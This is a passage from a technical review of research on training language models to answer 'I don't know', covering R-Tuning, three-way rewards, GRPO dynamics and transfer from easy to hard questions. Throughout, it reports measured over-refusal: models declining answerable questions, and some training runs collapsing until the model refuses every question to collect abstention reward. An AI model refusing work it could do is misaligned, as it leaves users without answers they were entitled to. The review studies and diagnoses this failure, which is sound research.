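In the new domains, the two larger models still declined most of the questions that the original models had got wrong, but they also declined 40 to 49% of those the original models had got right, up from about 16%. The smallest model declined fewer of the questions its original had got wrong and more of those it had got right. The new domains were only slightly harder (the original models scored 3 to 7 points lower), so this was mainly a domain shift.

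In the MMLU test, the new subjects were no harder than the training subjects. The original LLaMA-13B scored 41% on the training subjects and 48% on the new ones. The smaller models declined to answer nearly all the questions. LLaMA-7B answered 10% of those in the training subjects and 13% in the new ones.

For the main version of R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues reported average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. On new subjects, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. LLaMA-13B gained 13 points on ParaRel and 10 on MMLU, while LLaMA-7B lost 3 on ParaRel. When the researchers trained on five datasets together and tested on a sixth, all three models improved by 1 to 5 points.

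R-Tuning also made the models refuse 87 to 99% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions. The comparison models refused at most 35%, even though their prompts allowed them to refuse. These tests contained no answerable questions, so the results don't rule out that the R-Tuning models would refuse those too.

### Over-refusal

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) later measured how much over-refusal the recipe causes. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, they report that the recipe cut the share of questions answered correctly from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They identify two causes of the over-refusal.

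One problem is that similar training questions can get opposite targets. Zhu and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of many questions marked "I don't know" were very close to those of questions that kept their answers. A model that can barely tell two questions apart may learn to decline both.

The other cause is that fine-tuning changes what the model can do, so labels made beforehand go out of date. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a short round of training on questions it already knew well. Its performance then improved on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had originally given the right option a probability below 50%. On TriviaQA, the corresponding share was 12%. Both figures count any improvement, however small, so the share of labels that became wrong was lower.

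R-Tuning's results suggest the effect can be large. On ParaRel questions from the training domains, ordinary fine-tuning raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy from 42% to 67%. The model could therefore answer many questions after fine-tuning that it had originally failed, and R-Tuning would have taught it to decline questions like them.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to discard failed questions on which the short round of training helped, then assign "I don't know" to the remaining failures where the model is least certain. They trained models on TriviaQA and tested them on Natural Questions, which was much harder for them. The table gives coverage and selective risk for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

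| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | Natural Questions coverage | Natural Questions selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 33% | 100% | 60% |
| Original model, told it may decline | 75% | 28% | 70% | 55% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | 41% | 70% | 70% |
| Basic refusal recipe | 59% | 23% | 43% | 60% |
| Zhu and colleagues' remedy | 54% | 20% | 47% | 59% |

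On TriviaQA, the basic recipe lowered selective risk from 33% to 23%. On Natural Questions, which is harder, the model declined 57% of the questions, but its selective risk was the same as when the original model answered them all. The remedy barely changed this result.

This is partly because training on TriviaQA made the model worse at Natural Questions in general. Ordinary fine-tuning raised selective risk to 70%, so the refusal recipe did avoid some of those errors. But telling the original model that it could decline gave a lower selective risk (55%) and much higher coverage. The older Llama-2-7B-Chat did somewhat better after the basic recipe. Its selective risk on Natural Questions fell from 71% to 63%, at 44% coverage.

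These results come closer to an easy-to-hard test than R-Tuning's do, because the original Llama-3 model's accuracy was 67% on TriviaQA and only 40% on Natural Questions. But the questions also came from a different source, and the training set included many questions that the model had failed.

### What the model learns from "I don't know"

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of how these targets work. When a training question involves facts the model has never learned, the model cannot work out the target from what it knows. It can still reduce its training error by learning which responses are common for such questions. It then falls back on those responses whenever it meets an unfamiliar question. In symbols, the fallback is the distribution of responses P that minimises

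Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target or reward for example i, and L is the training loss. The question itself doesn't appear in the formula, so the fallback is the same for every unfamiliar question.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half, while the correct answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

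They then trained three models on TriviaQA. The first was trained to give the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it did so more often as familiarity fell. The third had the same number of "I don't know" targets, but on randomly chosen questions, and its rate of abstention did not depend on familiarity. The pattern of abstention therefore depended on which training questions had "I don't know" as the target, not just on how many did.

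Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained on them when abstaining scored 0.

This is encouraging for transfer, since a model does not need to have seen a particular hard question to decline it. But in these experiments, the training and test questions came from the same source, and both included unfamiliar ones. An easy training set would have only a few unfamiliar examples, and these would determine the model's fallback. If the developer had given them ordinary answers, the model would learn to guess.

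Unfamiliarity also differs from difficulty, as with the Olympiad problem. Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by how badly the original model did on a question, which works for trivia because failure there usually means a missing fact. Their results don't show whether a model would respond the same way to questions it gets wrong through faulty reasoning.

#### Errors that look familiar

Even on factual questions, models have difficulty learning to abstain when a wrong answer is strongly associated with the subject of the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of error from one caused by missing information. A model with no information about an obscure person may invent a birthplace, whereas one that writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is relying on a strong association between Obama and the city.

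To separate errors based on a learned association with the subject from other errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how much its predictions changed. A large change meant the error relied on what the model had learned about the subject. They then trained models to refuse questions that had led to one kind of error or the other, while still answering the ones they got right. The refusal rate reached 82% for errors without a learned association, but only 33% for errors based on one. Inside the model, errors based on an association looked much like correct answers.

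These familiar-looking errors made up 14% of Llama-3-8B's responses about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular. A hard mathematics problem that resembles a standard exercise might cause similar errors, since the model could apply a familiar method that doesn't work. This is a conjecture, because Cheang and colleagues tested only factual questions.

#### Dependence on the prompt and the context

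Learned abstention can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model for which half of the training prompts included an explicit instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts omitted the instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. If a test on harder questions also changes the prompt, researchers could therefore mistake the effect of a missing instruction for an effect of difficulty.

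In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that when all the retrieved documents are irrelevant, models often refuse questions they could have answered, and that R-Tuning makes this worse. A version of R-Tuning that included both helpful and irrelevant documents in the training prompts reduced the over-refusal. It trained the model to refuse only when neither the model nor the documents supplied the answer.

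Two studies from 2026 examine how choosing and rewriting training examples affects abstention, but both test it on unanswerable questions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* replaced responses in 2.5% of the fine-tuning data with abstentions. This increased abstention more when the researchers chose examples by their estimated influence on abstention than when they chose them at random, which fits Kang and colleagues' TriviaQA result. *Stick to What You Know* compared several ways of matching training responses to a model's knowledge. The version that refused most often identified the most unanswerable questions, but it also had the highest proportion of mistaken refusals.

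### Easy and hard questions about time

*When Silence Is Golden*, by Zhou and colleagues, directly compares easy and hard questions from TimeQA, a dataset in which each question comes with a long document and asks about a fact that changes over time. Questions in TimeQA-Easy usually state the relevant time explicitly, such as "Which title was conferred to Jorge Cori in 2009?" Those in TimeQA-Hard refer to it less directly, with phrases such as "early 1980s" or "after Oct 1969", so the model has to work out which period in the document applies. Both sets include questions that have no answer.

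The hard set was harder for strong models. With the document in the prompt, GPT-4o's exact-match score (the share of responses identical to the reference answer) was 40% on TimeQA-Easy and 30% on TimeQA-Hard. The small models that were later trained started at only 8 to 10% on both sets, and scored slightly higher on the hard one.

Zhou and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on one set of questions and tested each on both sets. They trained the first with supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the second on worked reasoning from a stronger model, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The table shows exact-match scores.

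| Training | Tested on Easy | Tested on Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Easy | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Fine-tuning on Hard | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on Easy | 42.7% | 29.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on Hard | 27.9% | 26.7% |

With reinforcement learning, the model trained on easy questions scored higher on the hard set (29.8%) than the model trained on hard questions (26.7%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that the small model could not get enough useful reward from the hard questions. But the result may depend on the reward, because the 26.7% matches a run that rewarded only word overlap with the reference answer. With the study's main reward, which also gave credit for exact matches, the model trained on hard questions scored 35.8% on the hard set, above the 29.8% for the model trained on easy ones.

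More importantly, these scores do not show whether abstention transferred, because exact match counts a correct "No Answer" the same as a correct answer. A model that declined every question in TimeQA-Easy would score 11.2%, higher than any of the fine-tuned models in the table. The 29.8% could consist almost entirely of correct answers, or it could include many correct abstentions. Zhou and colleagues give no separate abstention counts for the models trained on one level and tested on the other.

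After reinforcement learning, a model trained and tested on the easy set correctly declined 123 of 322 unanswerable questions (38%) and wrongly declined 228 of 2,544 answerable ones (9%). It therefore declined unanswerable questions at a higher rate, although most of the questions it declined had answers.

On TimeQA-Easy, reinforcement learning produced more correct abstentions than supervised fine-tuning. On TimeQA-Hard, it produced fewer, and the model answered many more of the unanswerable questions. The reward does not obviously explain this reversal, because answers earned less on average on the hard set than on the easy set, while a correct "No Answer" earned the same, which should have made declining more attractive. Zhou and colleagues suggest that correct abstention on these questions is harder to learn than guessing.

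#### Transfer to other subjects

The same study also tested whether abstention carried over from TimeQA to other kinds of question. For HellaSwag and MMLU, Zhou and colleagues made 12% of the questions unanswerable by removing the right option. They also used 3,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, of which 1,531 had no answer in the passage. The table shows the study's counts of correct and wrong abstentions on SQuAD, with percentages calculated from those counts.

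| Model and training | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 1,266 (83%) | 1,047 (71%) |
| 1.5B, fine-tuned on Easy | 1,052 (69%) | 665 (45%) |
| 1.5B, fine-tuned on Hard | 889 (58%) | 578 (39%) |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning on Easy | 11 (1%) | 4 (0.3%) |
| 7B, before training | 193 (13%) | 19 (1%) |
| 7B, fine-tuned on Easy | 1,062 (69%) | 330 (22%) |
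| 7B, fine-tuned on Hard | 1,031 (67%) | 359 (24%) |

Reinforcement learning on TimeQA-Easy cut the 1.5B model's correct abstentions from 1,266 to 11, and reinforcement learning on TimeQA-Hard cut them to one. Much of what training removed was indiscriminate refusal, since the original model had declined 71% of the questions that had answers. But training went too far and left almost no refusals. Correct abstentions also fell from 36 to 5 of 240 on HellaSwag and from 18 to 8 of 240 on MMLU.

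Supervised fine-tuning transferred better. For the 1.5B model, it reduced correct abstentions on SQuAD but reduced wrong ones more. After training on the easy set, the 7B model improved clearly, declining 69% of unanswerable questions and 22% of answerable ones. Its gains on the two multiple-choice sets were much smaller. It declined 33 of 240 unanswerable questions on HellaSwag, up from 7, and 42 on MMLU, up from 17.

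Reinforcement learning doesn't always destroy abstention on new datasets. *Abstain-R1* reports better refusal of unanswerable questions on two benchmarks not used in its training. The two studies used different data, models and rewards, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results. Neither result covers questions that have answers but are too hard for the model.

#### Constant abstention

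Zhou and colleagues also tried to encourage abstention by raising the share of unanswerable questions in the TimeQA-Easy training set from 12.4% to 50%. The resulting model declined every test question, including the 2,544 answerable ones as well as the 322 unanswerable ones.

A calculation shows why this can happen. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point and an exactly right answer earned 2. Suppose that, early in training, the model can answer 20% of the answerable questions and gets nothing for partly right answers. With the original mix, answering everything earns 0.876 × 20% × 2 = 0.35 points per question on average, while always abstaining earns 0.12. With the balanced mix, answering everything earns 0.20 and always abstaining earns 0.50. Abstaining then earns more until the model becomes much more accurate, and a model that never answers gets no practice at answering.

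Zhou and colleagues balanced the training set by discarding answerable questions, which also shrank it to about a quarter of its original size. The smaller size may have contributed to the collapse.

### Separate results on hard problems

The TimeQA comparison would be much more informative if it gave the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does report right and wrong answers separately for AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for secondary-school students. The most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of attempts to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

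The study used reinforcement learning and compared different rewards for abstaining, rather than easy and hard training sets. It therefore shows that a model can learn to abstain selectively on contest problems, but not that training on easy questions is enough to teach this.

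## Reinforcement learning that rewards saying "I don't know"

Fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples relies on labels that go out of date as the model improves. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the reward always applies to the model's latest responses. Whether the abstention carries over to harder problems depends on whether the model learns to judge if it can solve each problem or only becomes more inclined to answer or to decline in general.

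### Three-way rewards and group comparison

A three-way reward gives one score to a right answer, another to a wrong answer and a third to abstaining. A common choice is +1, −1 and 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns 2p − 1 on average, which puts the threshold from Chow's rule at 0.5. For any rewards R (right), A (abstain) and W (wrong), the break-even success rate is

(A − W) / (R − W).

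Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5, for example, moves the break-even rate from 50% to 75%.

Many developers apply these rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The standard version then divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The invented example below shows two groups of eight responses, with advantages before the division.

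| | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 5 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 1 |
| Average reward | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| Advantage of a right answer | +0.625 | +1.375 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −1.375 | −0.625 |
| Advantage of "I don't know" | −0.375 | +0.375 |

Training discourages abstention on the easier question and encourages it on the harder one, even though neither is labelled by difficulty. The advantage for abstaining changes sign where right and wrong answers are equally common, again at a success rate of 0.5. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that always abstains therefore gets no signal to try answering.

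#### TIAR's variable abstention reward

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) vary the abstention reward with question difficulty. They estimate p as the share of correct answers among the group's attempts, excluding abstentions, and set the abstention reward to 1 − 2p. Abstaining then gives a reward of 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed, and −1 if all succeed.

This leaves the break-even rate at 0.5, since 1 − 2p exceeds 2p − 1 only when p is below 0.5, but it strengthens the incentive. On a question with a 20% success rate, answering earns −0.6 on average. Abstaining earns 0 under the fixed reward and +0.6 under the variable one, so the gap doubles from 0.6 to 1.2.

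Putting the new value directly into the reward also changes the group average. Suppose a group contains one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The abstention reward rises from 0 to 0.67 and the average from −0.5 to −0.33, so the right answer's advantage shrinks from 1.5 to 1.33. Developers most want to reinforce rare right answers to hard questions. In a trial of this direct version, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. TIAR therefore calculates all the advantages with the fixed reward first, then adds 1 − 2p to those of the abstentions.

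Pan and colleagues trained two models with about 8 billion parameters on 656 factual questions. All the questions had answers, but the models did not know many of them. On AbstentionBench, TIAR beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 test sets, using a score that combines the precision and recall of abstention. This result comes from a single training run, and the benchmark has no group of questions that are merely too hard.

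### Does the model judge each problem?

Bottman and Oblomkov's grade-school experiment tests more directly what a model learns from such rewards. As described earlier, answering everything and declining everything earned the same on average at a penalty of 2.34 for wrong answers. This critical penalty follows from the model's average success rate p of 0.701 before training:

p / (1 − p) = 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.34.

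The table shows how many new problems the model answered after training at four penalties. Before training it answered 98%.

| Penalty | Relative to the critical penalty | Break-even success rate | Problems answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | one quarter | 37% | 99% and 97% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 times | 65% | 97% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 times | 75% | 94% |
| 9.38 | four times | 90% | at most 1% (two runs) |

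As the penalty rose, coverage stayed close to 100% and then fell almost to zero. If the model had judged each problem separately, coverage would have fallen gradually, with the hardest problems dropping out first. The earlier results for individual problems also suggest that it did not judge them separately. It answered most of the problems it should have declined under the mild penalties, and declined even the ones it was surest of under the harshest.

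At 1.25 times the critical penalty, the model kept answering although its initial success rate of 70% was below the 75% needed to break even. Its accuracy passed 75% within 40 training steps. This gain came mainly from improved skill rather than from skipping hard problems, because accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in a run where the model hardly ever abstained. At four times the critical penalty, accuracy reached only 77 to 80%, short of the required 90%, and the model had stopped answering by step 80. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race in which accuracy must pass the break-even rate before answers become too rare to learn from. They see the same mechanism in earlier work on Reinforced Hesitation, another three-way reward, where excessive abstention was temporary under one penalty and permanent under a harsher one.

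#### Why easy and hard problems move together

Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis also suggests why a model's behaviour on one problem depends on the others. They simplify the model's choice to one between two options. If h is the probability that the model answers a given problem, a group of eight responses pushes it towards answering by an expected amount proportional to

7 × h(1 − h) × [p − λ(1 − p)].

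The term in square brackets is the average reward for answering when a wrong answer loses λ points, so it is positive on problems worth attempting and negative on the rest. The factor h(1 − h) is largest when the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, and approaches zero as the model gets closer to always answering or never answering.

All these pushes change the same model, so an update from one problem also affects other problems. The size of the effect depends on how similarly the two problems respond to changes in the model's weights. If problems respond very similarly, the total push from the training set matters more than the push from any one of them. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this similarity on a logic task and found that an update at the start of training moved the model's choice on every problem almost equally. They did not measure it in the abstention experiment.

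Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3, and "I don't know" scores 0. On a problem the model solves 90% of the time, answering scores 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = +0.6 on average. On a problem it solves 30% of the time, answering scores 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8. The model should therefore answer the first and decline the second. But a policy that learns only the average over its training problems treats both the same way, and whether it answers or declines depends on the mix of easy and hard problems in training.

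| Training problems | Average reward for answering | What this policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| All solved 90% of the time | +0.60 | answer both |
| 90% easy, 10% hard | +0.36 | answer both |
| 75% easy, 25% hard | 0 | no preference |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | −0.60 | decline both |

A model trained only on grade-school problems might therefore keep answering Olympiad problems, losing an average of 1.8 points per problem if it solves 30% of them. This is an inference, since Bottman and Oblomkov tested only new problems from the same grade-school set. The 1.25-times run is also evidence that training can teach a model to distinguish harder problems from easier ones to some extent, since that model abstained more often on the problems it had originally found harder. It still answered 89% of those harder problems, but its accuracy had improved, so some of them may have been worth answering.

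#### The "generous, then cut" schedule

If a strict penalty for wrong answers makes a model stop attempting answers before it has improved, a developer can apply the penalty later. Bottman and Oblomkov propose starting with rewards that clearly favor attempting an answer, then switching to the strict ones once the model succeeds often enough that attempts are still worthwhile under them.

The experiment used logic problems. The model could claim without proof that a statement followed from given facts and rules, which always earned some reward, or it could try to show that the statement did not follow, which earned more if a program accepted the supporting work. In three runs with strict rewards from the start, the model was soon trying to show this on only 4 to 15% of the problems where the statement did not follow, and it ended at 20 to 47%. In three other runs, a phase of generous rewards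 came first and raised the success rate of such attempts from 66% to 77%. After these runs switched to the same strict rewards, the model kept making the attempt on at least 67% of the problems where it was correct, and it ended at 78 to 82%.

The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small penalty for wrong answers and increase it as accuracy improves, which Bottman and Oblomkov did not try. This schedule might keep a model from declining everything, but it would not by itself teach it which problems to decline.

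### Collapse into constant abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that hard training questions can stop a model from answering easy ones. This is a risk of adding hard questions to the training set to correct a model that answers everything.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of factual questions it usually got right and ones it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model had to begin each response with one of two markers, for answering or refusing, so the researchers could read off the exact probability that it would answer. On 500 new questions that the model knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94 to 97% of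 the time, so it was refusing questions it could still answer.

To find the cause, Che and colleagues repeated the training but removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions. The median probability of answering the well-known questions then stayed at 100% in all three runs, so the hard questions had caused the abstention on the easy ones, as the calculation with the training average would predict. This also fits the theory, in which a model that stored a separate decision for each question would not collapse, because losses on hard questions could not affect its decisions on easy ones.

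#### Why a collapse lasts

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but it does little to restore lost answers once the model rarely answers. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's restoring force contains the same factor h(1 − h) as the reward's effect, so both weaken together. When the model answers one question in a thousand, this factor is about 250 times smaller than when it answers half of them.

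A developer who watches only the reward can also miss the problem, because a model that answers everything starts with a negative average reward, which climbs steadily towards zero as it abstains more. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model had almost stopped answering by step 10 and rarely answered for about 6,000 steps before recovering. Pan and colleagues trained for 20 steps and Bottman and Oblomkov for at most 200, so such a late recovery would be little help in runs of that length.

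Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the penalty's size when answers are rare. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one gives a wrong answer. After the division, the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A lone right answer gets +2.65, so the break-even success rate becomes 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, for instance, the model should abstain when its chance of being right is below 82%, but the updates favour answering whenever that chance is above 50%.

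These findings don't mean every three-way reward fails. Che and colleagues deliberately built a training mix on which answering everything lost points, and they note that this may not be true of TIAR's data. TIAR also uses a penalty of 1, which puts the break-even rate at 50%.

#### Search agents that refused everything

A model that rarely succeeds at the start of training can learn to refuse almost every question, even when the reward for refusing is very small. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal a small fixed reward. When that reward was 0.05, refusing was better than answering only if the model's chance of being right was below 5%. But the model refused 99.9% of the test questions and got none right. When trained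 the same way with no reward for refusing, it reached 49% accuracy.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues point out that refusing is much easier than searching in several steps. A model that has not yet learned to search can collect the refusal reward immediately, so it has no reason to practise searching. When they first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 example searches by a stronger model, the collapse disappeared. Even with a refusal reward of 0.20, the model refused only 24% of the questions and got 49% of all questions right. The TimeQA model that declined every question may have collapsed for a similar reason.

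Zhang, Fan and colleagues vary the refusal reward by question instead of fixing it. They set it to 1 − p^γ, where p is the model's success rate on that question, measured beforehand. Lowering γ makes the model attempt more questions, since the break-even success rate is 50% at γ = 1 but about 25% at γ = 0.2. They also lower the reward whenever the model refuses more often than expected.

| Training after the example searches | Questions refused | Questions answered correctly | Accuracy when answering |
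|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for refusing | 1% | 55% | 56% |
| Fixed reward of 0.20 | 24% | 49% | 65% |
| Variable reward, γ = 0.2 | 19% | 53% | 66% |

The variable reward produced more correct answers than the fixed one and slightly higher accuracy on the questions the model answered. But it needs the success rate for each training question, which requires reference answers. On a new, harder question, the model must still detect the difficulty without help.

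#### Training confidence instead

Che and colleagues' remedy removes abstention from training altogether. The model always answers and also gets a confidence score c between 0 and 1, and the developer applies a threshold afterwards. The reward is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards accurate confidence, and the first term rewards being right.

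The first term, a bonus for right answers, removes an incentive for the model to get worse at hard questions. Without it, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence receives an average reward of 0.79, while one that always answers wrongly and reports zero confidence receives 1.

In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%. This method also lets the developer change the threshold for harder questions, but this helps only if the confidence score still ranks right answers above wrong ones.

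### Limited control over coverage

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that changing the abstention reward gave very little control over how cautious a model was, although in principle it lets a developer choose this. They used +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and trained a separate model for each value of the abstention reward. The table shows coverage for three of their nine combinations of model and dataset.

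| Abstention reward | Break-even success rate | Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 52% | 74% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 51% | 73% | 43% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47% | 73% | 46% |

In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the model answered more questions as the reward for abstaining increased.

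Qwen2.5-7B was trained with a wider range of abstention rewards. At −1, the same reward as for a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, although abstaining should then earn more than answering only on questions with a success rate below 5%. Raising the reward further had little effect. Part of this pattern may be harmless. If a model either knows a fact or doesn't, few questions will have success rates between 25% and 75%, so moving the break-even rate within that range should change few decisions. But this cannot explain why Llama's coverage moved in the wrong direction.

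The trained models chose sensibly which questions to decline. With an abstention reward of 0, the original model would have got 84% of the declined questions wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared this with a threshold on semantic entropy, a confidence measure based on how well several sampled answers agree in meaning. At the same coverage, the figure for the threshold was 85%. Reinforcement learning therefore selected questions about as well as the external threshold, and its remaining advantage came from giving more right answers. All these models were trained and tested on the same dataset, so the comparison does not cover a shift in difficulty. If questions became harder, a developer could move the external threshold at once, while changing the reward would require retraining, with no assurance that coverage would change.

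Another way to control when a model abstains is to state the required confidence in the prompt. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trains models this way at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tests them at 65% and 85%. It compares four versions of the training, and none of the changes between them helped consistently. A separate model that judged the original model's answers worked better. Compared with the original model's own calibrated confidence, it raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20% to 31% and lowered selective risk from 23% to 14.5%. Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, so larger runs might give different results.

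### Training on unanswerable problems

Ordinary reinforcement learning for mathematics gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. A guess can never score worse than "I don't know", so the model has no reason to abstain. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured how this reward affects refusals, using about 40,000 competition problems and four models. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8% after training. Most of the trained models refused almost none of the unanswerable questions.

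They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. Another model wrote these by deleting or changing essential information, and in a manual check, 87% of the rewrites were correct. Refusing an unanswerable problem earned a reward of 1, and any other response earned 0. The table shows refusal rates after ordinary training and after training on the mixed set. SelfAware contains factual questions without known answers, and the last column covers rewritten competition problems that were not in the training set.

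| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The three larger models learned to refuse on all three tests, including the factual one. The smallest model hardly changed until 30% of the problems in its training set were unanswerable, when its average refusal rate rose to about 90%.

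The mixed training also reduced accuracy on problems that had answers, by 0 to 5 percentage points on grade-school problems, 1 to 2 on Olympiad problems and 3 to 10 on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. The last set has only 40 problems, so its figures are imprecise. Accuracy fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. When half were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

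These results cannot show whether abstention learned on easy problems transfers to hard ones. The models trained on competition problems. Two of the three refusal tests used easier word problems or factual questions, and the third was about as hard as the training set. More importantly, the models learned to refuse problems that had no answer. Refusing a problem that had an answer got a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, however hard the problem was.

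Such training could still make a model decline hard problems by accident. If the model can't tell unanswerable problems from difficult ones, refusing earns more reward on average whenever the chance that a problem is unanswerable exceeds the model's chance of solving it, such as 20% versus 5%. Shi and colleagues report only accuracy for the problems that had answers. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Olympiad problems fell from 25% to 23%, but we don't know how many of the other 77% it declined and how many it got wrong.

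This kind of spillover can happen, as Zhang, Fan and colleagues found with their search agents. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent trained without example searches refused 52% of the test questions, all of which had answers. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 47% to 59%, so the refusals were somewhat selective, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 47% to 31%. An agent that started with example searches refused only 2% after training on the same proportion of unanswerable questions.

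#### Harder factual questions

The best evidence here that models abstain more on harder questions comes from *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. Its reward for short questions is 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering earns more on average than refusing only when the chance of being right is above 10%. The short training questions came from TriviaQA and mathematics, and a quarter of the math problems were unanswerable. The tests included new TriviaQA questions and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models found much harder.

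| Model and test | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B on TriviaQA | 37% → 46% | 62% → 28% |
| MiMo-7B on SimpleQA | 2% → 2% | 51% → 14% |
| Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA | 34% → 45% | 66% → 29% |
| Qwen3-4B on SimpleQA | 3% → 2% | 71% → 13% |

After training, the models gave no answer to about 26% of the TriviaQA questions and about 84% of the SimpleQA questions, so they were more cautious on questions harder than the trivia they had trained on. Only 12 to 13% of their SimpleQA answers were right, a selective risk of almost 90%. This success rate is still slightly above 10%, the point beyond which answering earns more reward than abstaining on average. A developer who wanted fewer errors would have to reward refusals more.

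SimpleQA is hard for these models mainly because they lack the facts, so the result does not show that they would decline problems that require difficult reasoning. The study reports accuracy on the AIME contest problems but does not separate wrong answers from refusals.

One model in this study stopped refusing unanswerable questions when its prompt no longer included an invitation to say "I don't know". Shi and colleagues added such an invitation to every question, so their high refusal rates may depend on it too.

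## The difficulty and order of the training examples

Under a three-way reward, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only on questions the model usually gets wrong. The choice of training questions therefore determines how often training rewards abstention. Developers also choose the order of the questions, and many begin with easy ones. Most research on both choices concerns accuracy. Accuracy is a useful comparison because it transfers from easy to hard questions better than one might expect.

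### Accuracy after training on easy questions

Hase and colleagues trained models on easy questions, tested them on hard ones, and compared them with models trained on hard questions. Their main measure was

(E − U) / (H − U),

where E, H and U are accuracy on the hard test after easy training, hard training and no training. If these are 56%, 60% and 40%, easy training has recovered 80% of the benefit of hard training.

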